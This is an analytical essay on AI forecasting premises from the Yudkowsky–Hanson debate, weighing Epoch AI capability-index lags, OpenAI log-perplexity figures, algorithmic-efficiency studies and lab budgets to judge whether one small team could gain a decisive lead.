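Epoch AI has also measured how far the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are behind the best models of any kind. From January 2023 to October 2025, it found an average lag of 3.5 months (90 percent interval 1.1 to 5.3) and an average gap of 7 points. The lag varied widely over that period. No open-weight model matched GPT-4 until DeepSeek-V2, about 14 months later. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the leader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

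For January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the overall leader by four months, with a gap of 8 points. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the overall leader was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time since that date. An open-weight model counts as level with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the random resamples, so it can count as level even if it is somewhat worse. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise the average lag to six months.

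Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026, with a score of 151.6. The last leader with a lower score had lost its place on November 18, 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. By the strict rule, Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind. If the two-point gap with Gemini 3 Pro was not significant, the lag runs from December 11, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models took the lead from Gemini, and is a little over four months.

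The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight models are falling further behind, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch calculated the two averages differently.

Chinese developers publish the weights of nearly all their leading models, so their record overlaps with the open-weight one. Epoch AI found that since 2023 they have trailed American developers by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For this comparison, it treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. The longest lag was again from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V2. The average is longer than the open-weight lag partly because it excludes Llama, the American model that closed the gap in 2024.

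Those data end in December 2025, before any Chinese model had passed o3. Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026. Applying the same rule to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores puts Kimi K3 a little over four months behind the American frontier at its release, close to the smallest lag in the earlier data.

A four-month lead is longer than Bostrom's fast takeoff, which lasts weeks at most. The leads in the record are therefore too short to matter only if takeoff is moderate or slow. In 2026, any lead between Anthropic and OpenAI was too small for the index to measure.

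### Converting months into points

If both curves rise in a straight line at the same pace, either distance can be calculated from the other:

capability gap = pace × calendar lead

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer). At that rate, a three-month lead equals 14 × 0.25 = 3.5 points. If the whole field moved twice as fast, the same three months would equal 7 points.

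A follower can therefore stay exactly three months behind while the difference in capability between its best model and the leader's doubles. The pace has already changed once. Models without the reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year, and at that rate a three-month lead equals 1.5 points. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024 and estimated that the best score grew about 90 percent faster afterwards. The evaluation organization METR found in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research inside one laboratory, so another change is a real possibility.

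The conversion formula applies only to the milder case, in which all the companies speed up together. If one speeds up and the others don't, their curves are not parallel, and the lead grows in months as well as in capability.

The lags and gaps that Epoch AI reported don't fit the formula. At 14 points a year, a lag of 3.5 months should mean a gap of about 4 points, but Epoch AI reported 7. The four-month lag in early 2026 should mean a gap of 4.7 points, but the reported gap was 8. Using the slower pace from before September 2024 for part of the first period would widen the mismatch.

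Jumps in the curves, which occur because models arrive in releases rather than continuously, can't alone cause the mismatch between the capability gap and the lag in months in the 2025 figures. The area between two curves is the same whether we cut it into vertical or horizontal strips, even if the curves jump. So if both averages cover the same area, the average gap over time must equal the average lag over the levels reached, multiplied by the average pace.

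Most of the mismatch in the 2026 figures comes from the rule about ties. Epoch calculates the gap from the best estimates of the scores, so every point of difference counts, but it ends the lag as soon as the difference stops being significant. This shortens the lag in months without changing the gap in points. Under the strict rule, the lag is six months, which converts to 7 points. This is close to the 8 points Epoch measured and at the lower edge of its 90 percent interval of 7 to 11.

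The 2025 figures have the same problem with ties and another at the end of the period. We can measure the vertical gap between the curves on any date, but the horizontal lag only at a level both have reached. In October 2025 GPT-5 was about ten points above the best open-weight model with a score, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May. Those ten points raised the average gap but added nothing to the average lag, because nobody yet knew how many months it would take to close them. The average gap was also very uncertain, with a 90 percent interval of 0 to 14 points, which easily includes the 4 that the formula predicts.

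The strict six-month figure is therefore the better one to use in the formula. The shorter figures are instead reasonable estimates of how long it takes before a follower can plausibly claim to have caught up.

### What the index misses

Benchmarks become less useful for comparing models as scores approach 100 percent. Suppose one model's lead over another adds 1 to the term a(C − D) in the equation for the index. In the middle of the curve, that lead raises the expected score from 50 percent to 73 percent, which is easy to see. Near the top, it raises the score from 98.2 percent to 99.3 percent, a difference that a few faulty questions could hide. Any two leaders would therefore look close on a set of tests that both companies have nearly mastered. Epoch reduces this problem by adding harder tests, which is one reason old scores keep changing.

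Developers can also tune their models to score well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public benchmark scores. If so, the true open-weight lag is longer than the measured one.

The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to using one scale for the whole period. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark belongs to the era whose models it was designed to tell apart. They divide the history into three eras, called early scaling, reasoning and agentic (when models carry out long tasks with software tools). For each era they chose a few benchmarks, ran most of them on that era's models, and combined the results into a score. The early scaling tests were mostly short word problems, multiple-choice questions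 and programming exercises that required a single function.

Measured this way, the gap opens and closes in cycles. At the start of an era, a closed laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, and the others then work out what it did and catch up. Cloutier and colleagues find that the time open models need to match an era's first closed model has halved with each era.

The halving is compatible with Epoch's slightly growing lag because the two results measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues measure how long followers take to match the model that opened each era, while Epoch measures how far they are behind whichever model is leading at the time. Followers can reach a fixed target sooner in each era and still be just as far behind a frontier that is moving faster. The halving also rests on only three eras, and the analysts say they chose the tests partly on "personal taste and popularity".

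Cloutier and colleagues' criticism of the index scores is harder to dismiss. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is only about three points below o1, then the leading model. Yet they say nobody used R1 for any economically valuable work. This is surely an exaggeration, but a small difference on the index can clearly go with a large difference in what customers will pay for.

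A general score also averages over many fields, while a decisive advantage might require a lead in only one. A company far ahead in computer hacking or AI research could look ordinary on an index that includes dozens of other subjects. On cyber tasks, the UK government's AI Security Institute has put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. That is similar to or somewhat longer than Epoch's general lag for 2026, so at least in that field, the average doesn't hide an enormous lead.

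Finally, the index covers only models with enough public results. Epoch AI's tables have rows but no scores for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and for AI Co-Mathematician, an unreleased Google DeepMind system. Leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or competitive reasons. The public curves then show when a company released a model, which may be months after the company had it.

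### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5, the Hindustan Times reported. This measure of OpenAI's progress does not depend on benchmarks or, for the most part, on releases. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on development limits based on it and other measures.

Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, before any further training. The model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. For every token that actually comes next, we take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and then we average over the text:

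log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual token)

N is the number of tokens. A lower score is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. OpenAI used a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of the training data.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
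| Recent model, reportedly GPT-6.2 Astra | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | reportedly about 0.73 | 48% |

(The percentages assume natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure.)

The series is a useful check on the index because the two miss different things. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, notes that GPT-5.2 scored barely better on log-perplexity than GPT-4, which OpenAI released nearly three years earlier. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 is 27 points above GPT-4. Most of that progress came from training done after pretraining, including the training that produced reasoning models, and log-perplexity doesn't measure it. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

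Small changes in the number may also go with large changes in ability. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results started once it had a model at about 0.76. Mowshowitz accepts the account but doubts that it shows the lower score caused the results, since everything else about the models was improving too. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. If abilities appear suddenly, a leader only a few hundredths ahead could have a skill that its rivals lack.

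Readers can't directly compare these values with another company's, mainly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, and the negative logarithms add up to 1,000 for each. If one company's system splits the document into 1,250 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,000, the first model scores 0.80 and the second 1.00, only because their tokens differ in length. Even OpenAI's own series may not correct for a change in its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

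Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested dividing by the number of bytes in the document, which would remove this problem. The companies would still need a common test text. OpenAI's code is private, and a model trained on similar code has an advantage in predicting it. The companies also differ in their training data and in the training that follows.

Microsoft is an exception because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had access to the test set. Its MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, which Suleyman described as in the same ballpark as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. Microsoft was therefore at least four months behind OpenAI's best in pretraining, and probably more, since OpenAI must have finished that base model some time before the release.

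No such comparison was possible for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival on the index, because it had not published its own figures. Mowshowitz thought that securities law might prevent it from doing so until December 14, when the quiet period after its stock market listing was due to end. The step from 0.76 to 0.73 shows that OpenAI had something better than its public models. Determining whether the real gap between the two companies was larger or smaller than the public one would require the same information about Anthropic's internal models.

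## The premise that a few key insights would suffice

In a 2011 in-person debate with Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky guessed that people would need "about ten more insights" to build a mind, each the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality. He based this on a comparison of what cognitive scientists already understood about the mind with what they didn't. He was sure it would take more than one insight and fewer than a thousand, and he doubted it would take a hundred.

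In the transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky published, Yudkowsky also gives the number "one or two", but in answer to a different question. Hanson had said that a machine in a basement would need a series of powerful new ideas to overtake the rest of the world, and Yudkowsky thought one or two would do. His guess of ten was for the number of insights needed to build a working mind.

He defined an insight as knowledge that "decreases the cost of solving a whole range of governed problems", as calculus did for physics. Hanson accepted that such insights exist but thought their sizes probably follow "something like a power law", with a few large insights and many small ones. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, lost most of its funding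 a few years later, and dispersed. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern tools would have helped Engelbart much, because he would still have lacked the thousands of small insights that make those tools effective.

Hanson made the same point about minds by comparing them to New York. Someone could build a new city in the desert with better roads and subways, but few people would move there, because a city's value comes mostly from its many people doing many specific things. He called this "content", as opposed to architecture.

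A power law alone doesn't settle who is right, because the two men were in effect disagreeing about how steep the distribution is. Suppose there are 1,000 insights, and the nth largest contributes 1/n as much as the largest. The top ten then contribute 39 percent of the total, and Hanson's small insights matter most. If the nth largest contributes only 1/n² as much, the top ten contribute 94 percent, and the largest alone contributes 61 percent.

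People often conflate the claim that a few insights suffice with two others: that the resulting design is simple and that the insights come suddenly. Any of these can be true without the others. A few physical principles explain how to steer a rocket, but rockets are complicated machines. A simple design might take decades of small corrections to find. And a long series of small steps can end in sudden success, as when someone dials a phone number. Yudkowsky pointed out that a caller who gets only 90 percent of the digits right does not reach him at all.

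### Large and small ideas in current models

Three ideas since 2011 are good candidates for large insights. In 2017, Google researchers published the *transformer*, a network design in which each piece of text can draw directly on all the earlier pieces. Next-token pretraining turned out to give a single network a wide range of abilities. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, which strengthens whatever led to correct answers, produced the reasoning models of 2024 and after. All three fit Yudkowsky's definition, since each made a range of problems easier to solve.

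Reasoning training had an especially visible effect. By one estimate, switching to reasoning models had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the models cost much more to run. Epoch's index also began to rise faster after these models appeared.

People who build the models tend to attribute progress to many contributions rather than a few key insights. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2023 that GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 through a large number of small gains. Google's paper on PaLM 2, a model from the same year, credits more people for the data (18) than for the architecture, and more still for the infrastructure. Large training runs also fail in many ways, and someone has to find a fix each time. For example, the adjustments to the model can explode or shrink to nothing, and the chips can run out of memory.

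Both descriptions could be accurate, because counting ideas doesn't show how much each one contributed.

### Breaking the gains into single innovations

Analysts can measure a better method by how much less training compute developers need to reach the same performance. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that pretraining language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace that gain to particular innovations.

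Gundlach and colleagues began with a small modern transformer and undid one improvement at a time, measuring how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. The improvements included changes to how the network encodes word order and how its parameters are adjusted. Most saved less than half of the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the transformer itself, predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Even with published estimates for better data and other things they hadn't tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this scale.

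They then asked whether the gains grow with the size of the training run. They trained transformers of different sizes and did the same with LSTMs, the older networks that read text one piece at a time and keep a running memory. Each design's error falls as a power of compute C, once the part of the error that no model could remove is subtracted:

LSTM error = A × C^(−a)

transformer error = B × C^(−b)

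If b is larger than a, the transformer improves faster. Setting the two errors equal shows how many times less compute the transformer needs to match an LSTM trained with compute C:

gain = k × C^(1 − a/b)

Here k is a constant. For example, if a were 80 percent of b, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the gain four times as large. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain at a modest level of performance and a 29-fold gain at a better one, and they estimate a gain of about 77-fold for 2017 training budgets. Extending the curves to typical 2023 budgets gives the following breakdown.

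| Innovation | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

(The gains multiply to about 3,360, so the shares are shares of the logarithm.)

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended that developers with more compute use it mainly to train larger models and increase the training data more slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this mistake two years later, when they found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations give similar results for small models and diverge for large ones.

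This breakdown looks much more like the steep power law than the shallow one, which is good evidence for Yudkowsky's side. It falls short of the estimate of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, but even if small innovations explained that entire gap, the two largest changes would still account for a little over 70 percent of the total.

The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. The largest networks had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude in compute. The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, since researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Similarly, people long thought an older training procedure was inherently worse for transformers, until the right settings nearly closed the gap. However, when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent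 in each direction, the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain.

Efficiency is also an imperfect measure of which changes were necessary. Some changes barely reduced compute but made training more stable, so a run without them might have failed. These changes get almost no credit in a breakdown by efficiency. The transformer's enormous advantage at 2023 budgets was available only to developers who could keep a run of that size going, and the small insights Hanson described helped them do that.

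### Progress after the transformer

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained models on combinations of the two, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the whole period, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two separate gains.

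The measurements start from GPT-2, which was already a transformer trained to predict the next token, so they cover only the period after two of the largest insights. Most of the gain in that period came from patient work on the content of the training data. GPT-2's 2019 training data contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, curators were filtering scrapes of the whole internet with programs trained to recognize text that makes models better. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for everything compute doesn't explain.

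The balance could be different at the frontier. Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per run, about a thousandth of the 2023 budget in the table above. They suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering because they have spare capacity. They also think the model improvements mattered mainly because they made larger runs possible, a benefit their measurement can't show.

### The yearly rate

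Estimates of how fast AI software improves vary widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, collects estimates for pretraining with error bars that run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess, which also covers the training after pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

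Most of the uncertainty comes from poor data. Companies often don't disclose their training compute, and few benchmarks stay useful for long. The estimates are also sensitive to statistical assumptions. Ho's earlier model assumed that every lab had equally good software on any given date, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could have made progress look as much as nine times as fast as it was. A direct comparison avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold gain per year.

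The measured rate of progress can be high even if researchers don't keep making large discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if transformers of the same design were trained with more compute each year, their advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same models would show no progress. Part of the measured rate may therefore come from one idea from 2017, the transformer, whose benefit grew as companies bought more chips.

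Ho doubts that this is the whole explanation, because models improved a good deal in a recent year when training compute grew little. He attributes more of that year's improvement to better data.

### Simplicity and suddenness

The claim that the design would be simple has held up well. GPT-3 was mostly one very large transformer, which made it less complicated than AlphaGo, the Go program that combined a search procedure with two networks. When Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the main changes made to the transformer since 2017, performance improved with scale at nearly the same rate as it had with those changes. Yudkowsky later told Richard Ngo that systems like GPT-3 were simpler and more general than even he had argued they would be. But he made no clear prediction of this in the original debate. One of his main arguments was that the human genome is small, but its size doesn't show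 how many discoveries people need to make to understand the brain it builds.

Simplicity also doesn't help a leader stay ahead, because a design that fits in a short paper is easier to copy than one with thousands of carefully adjusted parts.

The evidence on suddenness is less favorable to Yudkowsky. Katja Grace studied decades of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and other fields for a 2013 report, which Hernandez and Brown quote in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). She found that improvements "tend to be incremental", forming fairly smooth curves on the scale of years. The transformer fits this pattern less well. It arrived in a single paper, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more uneven than the smooth curves suggest. But its benefits increased with the size of the training run, so they came gradually. Reasoning training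 is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, because it had a large effect within months.

None of this rules out a threshold later on. Hanson granted that there would be one for whole-brain emulation, a computer model of a scanned human brain, because an emulation that is almost right does nothing useful. The last small correction would have an enormous effect, although it might be no more of an insight than the earlier ones.

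### From an insight to a lead

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky distinguished whether a much more powerful design exists from whether one group would get it first and keep it. Hanson kept returning to the second question. He said that lots of people have computers in their basements, so the winner's machine needs an advantage over everyone else's.

An insight gives its discoverer a decisive lead only if it stays private, so an idea can bring the field a 352-fold gain without giving anyone a lasting lead. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built the GPT series on it. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and DeepSeek seemed to have caught up within months.

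A private insight also loses value as rivals improve in other ways. Analysts call training compute multiplied by software efficiency *effective compute*. If everyone else's effective compute grows g-fold a year, an insight that multiplies the leader's by m puts it ahead by

months of lead = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If software adds a threefold yearly gain, the combined yearly growth factor, g, is about 12, and a secret that gave a tenfold gain would provide a lead of about 11 months. With Ho's guess of a tenfold yearly gain from software, the lead would be about seven months. These figures are rough because the growth rates already include the effect of past insights, but they give a sense of how large a secret would have to be. An 11-month lead would be long enough if takeoff were fast,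 but far too short if it were slow.

The insight also has to be useful without much compute. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM was modest in small experiments, so a team without much hardware would have gained little from it and might not have noticed its importance. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the available training compute, and help again only when the developer buys more chips.

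Not every insight has to depend on huge training runs. Better data gave large gains in Patel and Han's small models. Yudkowsky was imagining an idea that would make huge runs unnecessary, but nobody has publicly shown one.

### A decisive insight still to come

Someone who accepts all of this can reply that the decisive insight hasn't been found yet. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, holds a similar view. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expects another age of research from 2026 on. His own company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion and published very little about its work.

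The reply is reasonable and consistent with Yudkowsky's original number, because three large insights since 2011 would leave room for several more out of ten. But a defender could say the same after every advance, so the reply needs a prediction about the next large insight. The premise, as used in the forecast of a decisive lead, would gain support if one company found that insight and rivals with similar budgets couldn't match the result for a year or more. Evidence against it would be several companies having the insight within months, as happened with reasoning models.

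The verdict on progress so far is *mixed*. A few ideas account for most of the measured gain in efficiency, contrary to what Hanson's talk of thousands of small insights suggested. But those ideas needed a great deal of small-scale work on data and engineering before they produced large gains, and none gave its discoverer a lasting lead. The claim that one further insight will decide the race is *untriggered*, and the past record gives it only limited support, because the large insights so far have been published or quickly matched.

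## The premise that a small team could build it

The strong form of this premise is that a handful of programmers with ordinary computers could build human-level AI before any large organization did. It follows naturally from the premise that few insights are needed, because people who only have to think of the right design don't need much equipment. Bostrom left open whether the project would be small or large, so the strong form is mostly Yudkowsky's.

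A project can be small in headcount, money or computing power without being small in the other two. Fifty people can spend billions of dollars, and a university can employ thousands of researchers who share a few hundred chips. Yudkowsky's basement team was small in all three.

### The Singularity Institute's plan

Yudkowsky's first plan was to use open-source software to start a whole AI industry, with a target date of 2010. Yudkowsky (2000) announced *The Plan to Singularity*, a long document describing it, on January 1, 2000. That July he and others founded the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a note added to the document, he called much of it obsolete and said that a "private research team" would now design a *seed AI*, an AI able to understand and improve itself. By January 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) was telling a mailing list that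 he had worked out how to build it himself "on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary PCs.

In another message, Yudkowsky argued that open-source development works best when people already understand what they are building and have running code that does something interesting. AI met neither condition, so he thought the early stages would probably need "a very tightly knit team". Goertzel (2001), who was developing a rival system, also thought a small team could succeed, estimating that a staff of 15 to 30 could turn that system into "a real AI" in one to three years.

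*Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* gives the institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement" the Singularity, but the institute never assembled a team to do this. In 2011, Yudkowsky was still making contacts so that it could build one "down the line", according to notes kept by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2011). The institute's history is therefore weak evidence about what such a team would have achieved.

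### The desktop estimate

Yudkowsky's figure for the hardware comes from a comment in the 2008 debate that he and Hanson published. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain. Yudkowsky thought Moravec was about right on how fast the machines would be, but had probably overestimated what a mind needs. He suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of 2008, or "maybe even a desktop computer from 1996", because evolution hadn't designed the brain especially well and neurons are very slow, at around 100 signals a second. He called this a rough guess with "no real numbers behind it".

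Other people's estimates were mostly much higher. A Foresight Institute article reproduces a calculation, based on the circuitry of the retina, that puts the brain at about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. By that estimate, a typical 2008 PC matched a guppy's brain and would have had to be at least 10,000 times as powerful to match a person's. Grace (2015) cites 10¹⁸ operations per second for simulating the firing of the brain's individual neurons. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky agreed with Yudkowsky. A second Foresight Institute article reports that Minsky kept insisting existing computers were fast enough, which the article took to mean a top-end PC, at about 10¹¹ operations per second.

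These are estimates of what it takes to run a mind. Creating one may take far more, as it does with current models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b uses about 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token it produces, which takes roughly 7 billion operations. Minsky's PC could in principle produce about 14 tokens a second, although it would need more memory than most desktops had in 2008. The model isn't a human-level mind, but it can do many things that no software could do in 2008, so Yudkowsky's guess about running a mind is less absurd than it first looks.

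Training the same model took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly as many as training GPT-3. At 10¹¹ operations per second, the PC would need about 100,000 years to perform them.

### What frontier models have taken

The numbers are even higher for the largest models. Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of some closed models from what is known about the chips and the length of the training run. Meta and DeepSeek published enough about their models to calculate it.

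| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Chips | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | reportedly 25,000 | over $100 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | up to 16,000 | not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | about 3 × 10²⁴ | 2,048 | $5.6 million (see below) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | a cluster of about 200,000 | about $500 million |
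| Leading closed models of 2026 | | no reliable public estimate | not disclosed | not disclosed |

(The figure for GPT-4's cost comes from Altman, and the one for Grok 4's from Epoch AI. The chips are of different generations, so their numbers aren't directly comparable.)

Training compute rose about 25-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4, in a little over two years. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published enough about the models that led in 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, for outsiders to make a comparable estimate.

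Anthropic's spending plans give a rough idea of the scale involved. On October 26, 2026, the company filed the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, it had $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the part for compute at roughly $800 billion. Much of this will go toward serving customers, so it isn't the cost of building a model. The company had also raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand, partly because its operations generated more cash than they used in the first half of 2026.

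The number of people is much less extreme. OpenAI had about 375 employees in January 2023, when it had already trained GPT-4. Anthropic's headcount for 2026 can be estimated from figures in its prospectus, which Mint reports as revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of the year and revenue per employee of $6.6 million over the latest twelve months. Dividing total revenue by revenue per employee gives 5,000 people, though the true average was probably a little higher because the nine-month figure omits a quarter's revenue. The estimate is about 4% of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, and it includes sales, legal and customer support staff.

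The number of people needed could fall. Mint also reports that Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and reviewing them takes time. Still, a very small group might one day direct enough AI workers to do what 5,000 people do now. It would save on salaries but spend heavily on the chips to run those workers.

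### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known apparent counterexample is DeepSeek-V3, a model from a Chinese company then little known abroad. It roughly matched the leading American models of the time on many benchmarks, and many people repeated the claim that it had cost about $5.6 million. If that had been the full cost, a few friends with a successful software business could have done the same.

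DeepSeek's technical report explains where the number comes from. The final training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s, and the company assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The chip hours cover pretraining, an extension that let the model handle longer documents, and the training after that. On 2,048 chips, they amount to about 57 days. The report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would be about $60 million at around $30,000 each.

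Research is probably the largest missing cost. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of it went into the final training of released models. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the same generation and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this estimate. Its technical report credits about 200 people.

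The $5.6 million figure is therefore probably accurate, but only as the cost of renting the chips for one successful run by a team that already knew exactly what to do. V3 does show that a company could get close to the frontier with much less compute than the leaders used. It took about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute and was clearly better, but it came 21 months later and built on methods that many other groups had published. A low-cost follower makes it harder for a leader to stay ahead, which is nearly the opposite of what the premise requires.

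### Small laboratories with large budgets

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Sutskever's company, is a better test because it set out to reach superintelligence with a small staff. Sutskever founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, and it had no other product. According to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), it had just over 50 employees in August 2026 and $7 billion in funding, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites *The Economist* for a funding total of $8 billion. Globes expects SSI to return Nvidia's money by buying its chips. SSI therefore has about 1 percent of Anthropic's headcount, but far more money than a few programmers could raise without Sutskever's reputation.

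After two years, SSI had published no research, and its website had long consisted of a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs, according to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said that its first model would come out that month. Around the same time, Martin Casado, a partner at another SSI investor, wrote that he had access to an unnamed model that would be the most important release of the year. Rumors followed that the model could update its own parameters as it read, whereas existing models keep new information only in a temporary store.

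Such a model would matter a great deal for this premise because, according to the experts Globes consulted, it could make very large amounts of computing less of an advantage. But the reports were secondhand, and two of the most prominent came from people whose firms stood to gain. SSI was not among the eight developers within seven points of the top of Epoch's index at the end of August. The new frontier models listed in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* in November came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

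SSI is one of many such companies. According to Singh, *The Economist* counted 29 research laboratories founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35 percent had released anything commercial, and just over half had published code. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and launched a platform on which customers can adapt AI models. The platform is a respectable product for a young company, but it isn't evidence that a small laboratory can overtake the large ones. However, two years is a short time, and some of these companies aren't trying to build the most capable general model.

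Small teams have a much better record at finding ideas. In 2012, three people, one of them Sutskever, trained the image-recognition network AlexNet in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. It persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. Eight people employed by Google wrote the transformer paper, and their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight chips. Neither team could have turned its idea into a model like GPT-4 with the same equipment.

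### Whether better ideas could replace the compute

Yudkowsky has since accepted that the most interesting results came from enormous amounts of compute. In his later discussion with Ngo, he attributed this to the researchers' cognitive limitations rather than to a basic fact about computer science. On this view, people bought chips because they couldn't think of anything better, and someone who understood intelligence properly would need far fewer.

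The human brain gives this premise some support. A person learns to reason from much less text than a language model reads, and Sutskever, too, considers poor generalization a fundamental problem with current models. But the brain may do a lot of computing. Over twenty years, or about 6 × 10⁸ seconds, it would perform about 6 × 10²² operations at the lower of the two estimates above, less than GPT-3's training took. At the higher estimate, it would perform about 6 × 10²⁶, slightly more than Grok 4's training took. The brain can therefore show that current training is wasteful only if the low estimates are right. Even then, it can't show that a desktop is enough, because Minsky's PC would take 20,000 years to perform 6 × 10²² operations.

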